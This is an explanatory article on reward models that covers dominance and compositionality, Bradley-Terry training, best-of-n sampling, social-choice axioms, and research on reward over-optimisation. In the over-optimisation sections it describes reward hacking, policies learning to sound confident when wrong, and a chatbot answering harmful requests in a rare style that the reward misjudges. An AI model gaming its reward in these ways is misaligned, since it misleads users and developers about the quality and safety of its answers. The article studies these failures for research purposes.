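# Dominance and compositionality in reward models

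## What reward models do and what the two properties mean

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the better people would judge the response to be. Language model developers build reward models because human judgment is slow. They fit a reward model to a limited set of human judgments, then use its scores in place of further judgments to train a language model and to choose among that model's answers.

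A reward model can agree with people on most pairs of responses and still score some pairs in ways no sensible judge would defend. Two properties with a long history in economics and decision theory, dominance and compositionality, make this complaint precise. Dominance requires that a response score higher than another if it is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. Compositionality requires that the score of a whole depend in a regular way on the worth of its parts. Researchers have studied both ideas in reward models piecemeal and under various names, and there is no agreed definition of the pair.

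### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained mostly on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better response in each pair. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training language models from human feedback gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names the scattering of short wavelengths, while the other vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere. Annotators sometimes also grade how much better the winner is, and early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale for this. But almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course. A language model can also take the annotator's place. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which humans supplied the helpfulness labels and a language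 model supplied the harmlessness labels.

To turn pairs into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its reward r, then the probability that A beats B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Training looks for the reward function that makes the annotators' choices most probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose A over B, that means making this quantity small:

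L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will choose A, and the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Adding 100 to both rewards changes none of these numbers. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss fixes the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 7 for an answer about cooking and 5 for an answer about tax law is therefore no evidence that the cooking answer is better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* for also collecting comparisons across prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another.

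A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. Sun and colleagues contrast its training data with that of public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by the same formula. The leaderboards had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, whereas a typical response in reward-model training appears in only one comparison. The model also has to generalise a great deal because the responses a developer later wants to score are new. Whether their scores respect a given property depends on how the network extends the pattern in its training data.

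Sun and colleagues also list the assumptions about annotators that the formula requires. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a single truth, which is plausible for questions about arithmetic but much less so for questions about euthanasia.

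### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

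Lambert explains that developers can pick the winning responses by taking the top response for each prompt, or by pooling all responses and taking those with the highest scores overall. In his example with five prompts, pooling selects two responses to one prompt and none to another, and he warns that it can favour easy prompts. Pooling also compares rewards across prompts, and ordinary pairwise data do not determine that comparison because of the free constant.

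Reinforcement learning uses the scores more intensively. The language model, called the policy in this setting, generates responses and receives their rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-reward responses more likely. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty for how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt shifts the objective equally for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

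Sun and colleagues hold that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is true for best-of-n sampling but less clearly true for reinforcement learning, which optimizes average reward. For example, a policy that always gives a response with reward 4 has a higher average than one that alternates between responses with rewards 0 and 6. Squaring the rewards keeps the three responses in the same order, but the alternating policy now has the higher average, 18 against 16. Dominance depends only on order, so it is unaffected by any rescaling that preserves order. Additivity has two versions, discussed below, and only one of them still holds after such a rescaling.

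### Dominance over attributes and over voters

On one reading, the "respects" in which one response can be better are qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Lambert points out that a reward model compresses all of these into a single number, along with tone, format, length and taste. Attribute dominance is a minimal condition on this compression. If two answers to a medical question agree word for word, except that one gives the right dose and the other the wrong one, the answer with the right dose must score higher because there is nothing to weigh against accuracy. If one answer were more accurate and the other kinder, dominance would permit either order.

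The condition depends on the list of attributes. An answer that wins on accuracy and helpfulness may still deserve to lose if it is dangerous and the list omits safety. Each attribute also needs a direction that counts as better. For length, someone has to decide for each prompt whether longer is better.

On the other reading, the respects are voters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reject treating annotators' judgments as noisy measurements of one true value, at least where people disagree because they hold different values. They treat annotators as voters and the reward model as the outcome of the vote, which they judge by the conditions social choice theory applies to voting rules. The most basic condition is Pareto optimality, or unanimity, which requires the result to rank A above B whenever every voter does. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and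 Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, write it as a condition on the reward function, that r(A) > r(B) whenever all voters prefer A to B. Voters in this setting submit rankings without ties, so "at least as good for everyone and better for someone" is equivalent to "better for everyone". Ge and colleagues proved that, for linear rewards, training on the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee Pareto optimality.

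They also study pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to reproduce the ranking formed by the majority's preferences between pairs of responses, when those preferences form one. Sometimes they form a cycle instead, and the condition doesn't apply. For example, if three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) connect the two readings in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Some developers ask for responses to be judged against written principles, such as "prefer the more helpful response" and "prefer the less toxic one". Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. With the two principles above, a reward model violates Pareto optimality if it gives a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than its rival, and this also violates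 attribute dominance.

When the voters are people, Pareto optimality and attribute dominance are different conditions. Suppose every annotator respects attribute dominance, so they all prefer A whenever A dominates B in its attributes. A Pareto-optimal reward must then rank A above B. But the annotators may also all agree on a trade-off, such as accepting a slightly curt tone in exchange for the correct dose. Pareto optimality requires the reward to follow that preference too, while attribute dominance does not. Pareto optimality is therefore the more demanding condition for annotators of this kind.

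How often either condition applies depends on the number of attributes or annotators. If k attributes vary independently and never tie, the chance that one of two random responses wins on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is one in four for three attributes and one in 512 for ten. For twenty annotators who judged independently, it would be about one in 500,000. Real annotators agree far more than this assumes, but unanimity still becomes rarer as their number grows. Hollender and Kraiczy give this as a reason for thinking that Pareto optimality is a stronger constraint with a few principles than with many raters.

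A related notion, stochastic dominance, applies to gambles. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching any given level of outcome is at least as high as the other's, and is higher for at least one level.

### What "compositional" can mean

Writers use "compositional" and its neighbours in several senses, and it is easy to slide between them. Sometimes the reward itself has components. *REAR* (2026) splits the reward that a language model implicitly maximises into one component for answering the question and another for satisfying the user's stated preference, with a coefficient that balances them, and calls the result a composite reward. Elsewhere the parts are qualities. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) has a reward model return a pair of numbers, for helpfulness and verbosity, and reduces them to one score by a weighted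 sum whose weights represent the user. In work on mathematical reasoning the parts are stretches of the response: a process reward model, as Zhong and colleagues explain, scores each step of a solution separately. (Compositional generalisation is a different matter. It concerns whether a model copes with new combinations of familiar elements.)

Under a broad definition, a reward model is compositional if the reward of a whole depends on its parts by a fixed rule, whether those parts are components, qualities or steps. This definition excludes very little on its own, since almost any function of the parts is a fixed rule. To exclude more, it must also limit how the parts may interact.

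Separability is the weaker limit. It holds when the better of two versions of some parts stays better whatever the remaining parts are, provided these are the same in both. Economists call this preferential independence. In *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, a paper on how companies buy goods with many features, Engel and Wellman (2014) distinguish a mild form from a strict one. The mild form concerns one attribute at a time. For example, a buyer of hard drives prefers faster access at any capacity. Engel and Wellman think this form is natural in many domains. The strict form covers every group of attributes, so trade-offs within a group can't depend on attributes outside it. The same buyer may well violate it by giving up more warranty for speed on a large drive, where speed matters more, than on a small one. Separability without qualification means the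 strict form.

Additivity further requires that the reward of the whole be, after a suitable rescaling, a sum of values of its parts. The simplest example is a weighted sum of helpfulness and verbosity. For a user with weights 0.8 and −0.6, an answer with helpfulness 5 and verbosity 2 scores 2.8 and beats one with helpfulness 6 and verbosity 5, which scores 1.8. For a user with weights 0.8 and 0.6, the same answers score 5.2 and 7.8, so the order reverses. The rule is additive for both users, even though the first prefers less verbosity and the second prefers more.

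The phrase "after a suitable rescaling" covers rules that are not sums themselves but become sums when rescaled. For example, the product of two positive values is not a sum, but its logarithm is, and taking logarithms does not change the order of responses. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) lists both an additive and a multiplicative form as consequences of preferential independence, and notes that this condition is quite strong and does not always hold in practice. A stricter condition for a reward model is that the raw reward is itself a sum. The difference between two responses' Bradley-Terry rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. If the raw reward is a sum, then replacing a given part with a given better one produces a response that is preferred to the original at the same odds in every context. If the reward is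 a sum only after rescaling, the better version is still favored in every context, but the odds can vary.

Additivity is attractive because an additive value function takes fewer numbers to specify. *Separability*, a chapter from a philosophy course, considers an agent who cares about ten independent propositions. These can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and a general value function needs a number for each. An additive one needs at most twenty, one for each proposition and one for each negation.

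### How the properties relate

Separability implies dominance if, for each attribute, more of it earns a higher reward when the other attributes are held at some fixed level. For example, if response B has accuracy 2, helpfulness 3 and courtesy 1, and response A has 4, 3 and 2, we can turn B into A one attribute at a time. By assumption, raising accuracy from 2 to 4 increases the reward at some level of the other attributes, and by separability it also does so at B's levels. Raising courtesy from 1 to 2 then increases the reward again for the same reason, so A scores higher than B. The mild, single-attribute form of separability is enough for this argument.

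Two assumptions are easy to miss. The first is that the half-way response, with accuracy 4 and courtesy 1, is possible. Some combinations of attributes are impossible. For example, no answer is both ten words long and full of worked examples. The second is that the reward depends only on the attributes. A trained reward model takes text as its input, so it can give different scores to two responses that have identical attributes but different wording.

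Dominance does not imply separability. Suppose the reward is r = xz + y, where all three attributes are positive and x can stand for the amount of detail, z for the reliability of that detail and y for clarity. The reward rises whenever any one of them rises, so dominance holds. A detailed but unclear answer has (x, y) = (3, 1), and a sparse but clear one has (1, 4). At z = 1 the detailed answer scores 4 and the clear one 5, but at z = 2 the detailed answer scores 7 and the clear one 6. The preferred combination of x and y therefore depends on z, even though z is the same for both answers, which violates separability. This reward is not irrational, since detail is worth more when it is reliable.

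A counterexample of this kind needs at least three attributes. With two, fixing one leaves only the other to vary, and dominance settles that comparison. Whether a reward is a counterexample also depends on how one divides the response into parts. If detail and reliability count as a single part with value xz, the same reward is a sum of two terms. Engel and Wellman build their auctions on this idea, which they call generalized additive independence. It means that the total value is a sum over clusters of attributes, where attributes may interact within a cluster and clusters may overlap.

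Additivity implies separability, because any attribute that is the same in both responses contributes equally to both sums and cancels out. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that separability for every group of attributes implies additivity if the preferences are continuous and at least three attributes affect them. With only two attributes, separability does not imply additivity. For example, suppose a reward model gives these rewards for accuracy and clarity, each graded from 1 to 3.

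| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy 1** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Accuracy 2** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Accuracy 3** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Rewards rise along every row and down every column, so dominance holds and, with two attributes, separability holds too. Suppose the order came from adding a value for accuracy, a₁ to a₃, to a value for clarity, c₁ to c₃. The 3 in the top row is greater than the 2 below it on the left, so a₁ + c₂ > a₂ + c₁. The 8 is greater than the 7, so a₂ + c₃ > a₃ + c₂. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives a₁ + c₃ > a₃ + c₁. But the reward in the table is 4 for the first combination and 5 for the second, so no choice of values reproduces this order, with or without rescaling.

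### Adding a part

So far every response has had the same list of parts, but real responses differ in how many steps, claims or paragraphs they contain. Summing the parts and averaging them are similar rules, but they behave quite differently when the number of parts varies. Suppose a response has one part, worth 10, and gains a second good part, worth 4. The reward rises from 10 to 14 if it is the sum of the parts, but falls from 10 to 7 if it is their average, which is how some developers combine the scores of reasoning steps.

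When every response has the same number of parts, the average is additive, because it divides every sum by the same number. If the number varies, so does the divisor, and adding a part lowers the average whenever that part is worth less than the average of the existing parts. A response can then score lower than a rival even though it contains everything the rival does plus something useful. If having an extra useful part counts as being better in one respect, averaging violates dominance. Summing has the opposite weakness, because eleven trivial remarks worth 1 each outscore a single part worth 10.

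The sum also depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 5 from every part's value makes the two parts worth 5 and −1. Adding the second part now lowers the sum from 5 to 4, while the average still drops by 3. Comparisons between two versions of the same part cannot rule out such a shift, for the same reason that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant free. A developer who wants a sum to reward useful additions has to decide separately what kind of part is worth zero.

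## Why violations matter and when a property should not hold

A reward model that misjudges one response in a hundred would be good enough if developers only used it to grade responses. But they also use its scores to select responses, and misjudged responses can be common among the ones selected even if they are rare overall.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers to a medical question give the wrong dose, and the reward model scores these answers above all the others, perhaps because they sound more confident. The same answer with the right dose would dominate each of them. Best-of-n sampling then selects a wrong answer whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

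| Samples (n) | Wrong answer wins, if 1% are wrong | Wrong answer wins, if 0.1% are wrong | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3.62 |
| 400 | 98% | 33% | 4.99 |

The last column is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary output, log n − (n − 1)/n.

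This error would barely lower the reward model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. If the model ranks all other pairs correctly, it goes wrong only on pairs with exactly one wrong dose, which make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of random pairs. So it has about 98% accuracy but picks the wrong dose 63% of the time at n = 100.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If wrong answers score 5β more than the other responses, which all score the same, the odds of a wrong answer are multiplied by e^5, or about 148. A 1% chance of a wrong answer then becomes about 60%.

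How much a violation matters depends on where the error lies. If the reward model reverses two poor answers that both score below most others, selection discards both anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the extreme case of a harmless error, a constant added to every score. The violation rate is therefore an incomplete guide to harm, because a few violations near the top of the score range can do more damage than many among mediocre responses.

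### Why a low average error is not enough

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when training the reward model to a tiny average error prevents this. They measure the outcome by regret, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

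A training distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. But the ε guaranteed to be small enough shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response, and a language model has an enormous number of very rare responses.

For a fixed ε, a training distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and produces only responses whose total probability in training is below ε. Raising the true reward sharply on just those responses makes the bad policy optimal, but the average error stays small because the responses are rare. If ε is 1%, a hundred bad policies with no responses in common are enough to make every training distribution unsafe, since the total probabilities of their responses can't all exceed 1%. One example is a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary prose but could give harmful answers in a style that hardly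 occurs in the data, such as text with a cat emoji in place of every space. The problem can still occur with a KL penalty if, for every prompt, some bad response has a low enough probability under the starting model.

These are worst-case results, because a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The researchers call their findings weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

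Still, the argument helps to explain what dominance could add, since a low average error barely constrains the scores of rare responses, while dominance constrains all responses. For example, dominance requires an answer with the right dose to outscore the same answer with the wrong dose, even when both are written in emoji. But dominance doesn't settle the chatbot example, because a harmful answer is in one respect more helpful than a refusal. Neither dominates the other, so ranking them takes a judgment about trade-offs.

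### What studies of over-optimisation found

Researchers use "over-optimisation" for the point at which a policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, their formula for the gold reward under best-of-n is

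R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is not the penalty weight above). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back to zero. They chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the last d. Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

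Some kinds of error don't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for errors that are independent of quality and have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. With heavy tails, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward despite a KL penalty while being hardly any better than the starting model. So the errors to worry about are extreme ones and ones that go with a particular kind of response, like the confident wrong dose.

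Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere, with some exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. They also prove that for any method that uses an imperfect reward model, the worst-case loss is at least a quarter of √C times the reward model's root-mean-square error, where C measures how much more probable good responses are under the ideal policy than under the starting model. With C = 100 and an error of 0.04, no method can guarantee a loss below 0.1. Their own alternative to best-of-n is subject to the same limit, but it doesn't get worse as n grows.

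In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward sometimes fell from the start instead of rising first, and sometimes fell or stayed flat before recovering late. Over-optimisation was worse with noisy labels and with less training data. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, which is about how often real annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16.

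Updating the reward model as the policy changes helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model to be accurate on the current policy's responses produces better policies without new data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that over-optimisation decreases over repeated rounds of training, but the improvement begins to level off after three rounds.

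More data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. A policy can't do better than pick the best of these, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. By this formula, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, raises the achievable gain by a factor of about 1.4.

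They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted far better than curves proportional to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, it was barely distinguishable from a curve proportional to log M, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. If extra comparisons help so little, developers have a reason to look for constraints they can impose without collecting more comparisons.

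Accuracy on a fixed test set also does not reliably predict how good a policy a reward model will train, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stress. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning first and others by answering at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once trained policies with higher peak ratings. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise wins) and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the other policy peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be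 the cause. In addition, the ratings came from a learned evaluator, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

Most of these experiments rely on a learned gold model, which limits what they can show about dominance. They measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not whether the responses the proxy overrates are dominated. If the gold model violated dominance, a proxy that copied the violation would look accurate. The experiments support the general claim that errors among high-scoring responses matter, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from dominance violations.

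### Why dominance is hard to dispute

When a reward model prefers a dominated answer, its developer can't defend it by saying that the critic weighs things differently. That defense can answer most other criticisms. For example, a preference for a blunt, accurate answer over a kinder but vaguer one may be a flaw or a matter of taste. But if the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, helpfulness and courtesy, a dominating answer has the higher total for every choice of positive weights, because it scores higher on at least one attribute and lower on none. The same is true of any other rule that rises with each attribute. People who agree only on which direction is better for each attribute must therefore agree about dominated answers.

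Dominance applies even where people can't make trade-offs. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that some choices involve values with no common scale, such as whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom. Someone facing this choice may not prefer either option or regard them as equally good. But they can easily rank moving against moving with a slightly higher income.

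A single reward for each option can't represent her position. If moving and staying both get a reward of 5, the slightly higher income raises moving to 5.1. Moving then ranks above staying, and she need not accept that ranking. Any reward model will rank some options that people themselves don't rank. Dominance only requires that moving with the higher income rank above moving without it, which she already believes.

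Dominance is uncontroversial, but it is also a weak requirement. For example, a reward that gives courtesy 98% of the weight and accuracy 2% never violates it. Passing a dominance test is therefore only weak evidence that a reward is good, although failing one is strong evidence of a defect.

### Where dominance should give way

The case for dominance depends on the list of attributes being complete. If a law firm grades draft letters only on accuracy, clarity and thoroughness, a reward model should reject a draft that scores higher on all three but names a confidential client. Longer lists are safer, but dominance then applies to fewer pairs, as the previous section showed. Comparing a response with a copy that differs in only one detail helps, because most of the attributes missing from the list will then be equal.

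Many attributes are also good only up to a point. One allergy warning improves a recipe, but twelve make it worse. A developer can restore dominance by replacing "number of warnings" with "closeness to the right number", but the grader then has to make the difficult judgment of what the right number is, which depends on the dish and the reader. Similarly, the right amount of hedging depends on how doubtful the claim is. Tan and colleagues make a related point about helpfulness. Unlike length, it can't be measured from the text alone, because the grader has to work out what the user was trying to achieve.

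Another problem arises when the respects are voters, who can agree for incompatible reasons. Philippe Mongin discusses this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016). Suppose two annotators compare answer A, which recommends that a town build a bypass, with answer B, which recommends against it. One annotator is a shopkeeper who wants more traffic in the centre and is 90% sure the bypass will bring it. The other is a resident who wants less traffic there and is 90% sure the bypass will reduce it. Each gains 1 if traffic goes the way they want, loses 1 if it goes the other way, and pays 0.1 in tax for the road. Each therefore expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both prefer A.

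But the two can't both be right about the traffic. Either way, one gets 0.9 and the other gets −1.1, for a combined loss of 0.2. No shared estimate would lead both to favor the bypass, because the shopkeeper favors it only if the chance of more traffic is above 55%, and the resident only if it is below 45%. Pareto optimality still requires the reward model to rank A above B. A reward model that gave equal weight to the two people's actual interests would rank B above A, which seems more defensible.

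One response is to let a unanimous preference decide the outcome only when the voters agree about the facts. Developers could also ask annotators about values and settle factual questions separately. The problem should be less serious when the voters are written principles that a single language model applies, because every vote then rests on the same factual beliefs, though those beliefs may still be false. On questions such as the correct dose of a common drug, annotators who agree on the answer usually agree on the reasons too.

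### From separability to a sum

The main argument for compositionality is that it lets a reward model score combinations of parts that were not in its training data. This is easiest when the reward is a sum of values, one for each part. Debreu's theorem, from *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960), guarantees that such a sum can represent the ranking if the parts and the ranking are continuous, at least three parts matter, and every group of parts is separable. The values are then unique except for the choice of a common unit and a separate zero point for each part.

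The table of rewards for accuracy and clarity in the previous section shows why a third attribute is needed. The table was separable, but no sum could reproduce it. Suppose courtesy also matters and every group of attributes is separable. If courtesy can vary widely enough, then by continuity some increase in it exactly offsets a drop in accuracy from 2 to 1.

1. The table ranks accuracy 1 with clarity 2 above accuracy 2 with clarity 1. In the second combination, replace accuracy 2 by accuracy 1 and the extra courtesy, which is an even exchange. Accuracy is now 1 on both sides, so by separability clarity 2 beats clarity 1 with the extra courtesy at any level of accuracy.
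2. The table also ranks accuracy 2 with clarity 3 above accuracy 3 with clarity 2. Make the same even exchange in the first combination, which turns it into accuracy 1 with clarity 3 and the extra courtesy. By step 1, the second combination beats accuracy 3 with clarity 1 and the extra courtesy.
3. So accuracy 1 with clarity 3 beats accuracy 3 with clarity 1 when both have the extra courtesy, and by separability also when neither has it.

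But the table gives these combinations 4 and 5, which is the opposite order. So the table is impossible if courtesy matters and separability applies to all groups.

Ten parts form 1,022 groups that leave something out, so checking every group would be a lot of work. W. M. Gorman showed in *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968) that most of the checks are redundant. If two overlapping groups are each separable, then so are their union, their overlap and what is left of each after removing the other, provided that every part matters whatever the others are like. For ten parts in a row, it is enough to show that the nine pairs of neighbours are separable.

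Text doesn't vary continuously, so neither theorem applies directly to a reward model. With finitely many versions of each part, separability doesn't guarantee a sum, and one has to check further cancellation conditions like the one the table fails. The theorems still help show what someone commits to by accepting separability everywhere.

Additivity helps a reward model generalise to combinations of features it has not seen. For example, if a reward model has learned to score a correct but curt answer 6, a correct and polite one 8, and a wrong and curt one 2, an additive reward adds 2 for politeness everywhere. A wrong and polite answer therefore scores 4, even if no annotator ever saw one. This matters because a policy in training drifts toward combinations that were rare in the reward model's data.

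The same extrapolation is dangerous if the parts interact. If "curt" becomes "hedged" and "polite" becomes "confident" while the numbers stay the same, the additive rule again predicts 4, this time for a confident wrong answer. But that answer is arguably worse than a hedged wrong one and should score below 2. Because the rule rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, the policy would learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

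### Wholes that are not sums

Interactions like this are common. A recipe should give butter and flour in the same unit, whether grams or ounces. The better unit for the flour therefore depends on the butter line, so even the mild, single-part form of separability fails. No sum can rank both consistent recipes above both mixed ones, because flour in grams would need both a higher and a lower value than flour in ounces. Parts can also be substitutes. If two paragraphs contain the same allergy warning, each warning is valuable only when the other is missing, but a sum counts both and so rewards repetition.

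Mathematical proofs are a harder case because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. If each of ten steps scores 1 when valid and 0 when false, a proof with one false step scores 9 out of 10 even though it doesn't prove its conclusion.

For proofs, multiplying step scores is better than adding them. Suppose a process reward model gives the probability that each step is valid. One proof has ten steps at 0.95, and another has nine at 0.99 and one at 0.10. The sums are close, at 9.5 and 9.01, but the products are 0.60 and 0.09. If the steps' errors are independent, each product is the probability that the whole proof is valid. The product is still additive in the sense of the previous section because its logarithm is a sum. So proofs are a reason not to add raw step scores, but not a reason to reject compositionality.

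The logarithm no longer helps if a step is certainly false, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. Improving another step then leaves the product at zero. This is also a problem for dominance, which seems to require a higher reward for a failed proof with one false step than for a proof with that false step and another. Someone who wants a draft to repair would agree, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is proved would give both proofs zero. They disagree about whether the validity of each step is a relevant respect or only a means to a valid proof.

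The philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. In his example, the awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object and the awareness each have very little value on their own. Similarly, a joke can improve one letter and an expression of sympathy another, but a letter of condolence with a joke in it may be worse than either of those letters.

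Moore thought that each part keeps its own value and that the whole has a further value of its own. Other philosophers say that the joke itself becomes bad in that setting. The two accounts can assign the same total to every letter, so designing a reward model doesn't require choosing between them. On either account, which version of the letter is better depends on what surrounds the joke.

A defender of compositionality can redraw the parts, so that the recipe's two ingredient lines count as one part and so does the joke with its setting. This always works if the parts are large enough, but in the limit the whole response is a single part, and the reward model can't apply what it has learned to new combinations. Moore's extra term for the whole raises the same difficulty, because any function equals a sum of part values plus an unrestricted correction. The useful claim is the empirical one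 that a few interactions among small groups of parts account for most of what people value in a response. This may well be true for customer service replies but not for poems.

### What a sum over steps cannot express

Reinforcement learning usually scores a sequence of actions by adding up the rewards from each step, often with less weight on later steps. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks Markov rewards can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences. For each definition, they proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

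One of their examples is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. The reward for moving right from a given square is the same whether or not the agent moved right before, so no reward function can rank these four policies above all the others. In another example, the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. This has the same structure as the recipe with its units, and a sum fails for the same reason.

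Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These problems were tiny and artificial, so the shares are weak evidence about language models, but the results suggest that inexpressible tasks are not just rare exceptions.

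The limit disappears if the state contains the relevant history. For example, an ordinary reward can express the grid task if the state also records the direction of the first move. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, which makes a reward that depends on all of them hard to learn. Tan and colleagues mention that step-by-step rewards can't easily express keeping a promise or the coherence of a story unless the state is carefully designed. They suggest alternatives such as reward machines, which keep track of what has happened so far.

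For language models, whether this limit applies depends on the reward model's input. A model that scores the whole response with a single number is not subject to it, nor is a process reward model that is given the earlier steps when it scores the current one. The limit applies when a developer splits a response into claims, scores each separately and adds up the results. If the second paragraph of an answer contradicts the ninth but each is plausible by itself, this method cannot lower the score for the contradiction.

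## Theorems on whether training guarantees dominance

Dominance is hard to dispute, but ordinary training does not always guarantee it. Most theorems on this question concern Pareto optimality, the version of dominance in which the respects are voters. Suppose every voter prefers response A to response B, and training reaches the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss. If training can adjust each response's reward independently and the data cover all pairs evenly, A must get the higher reward, because ranking A above B lowers the loss on every vote about that pair. Otherwise, A may not get the higher reward.

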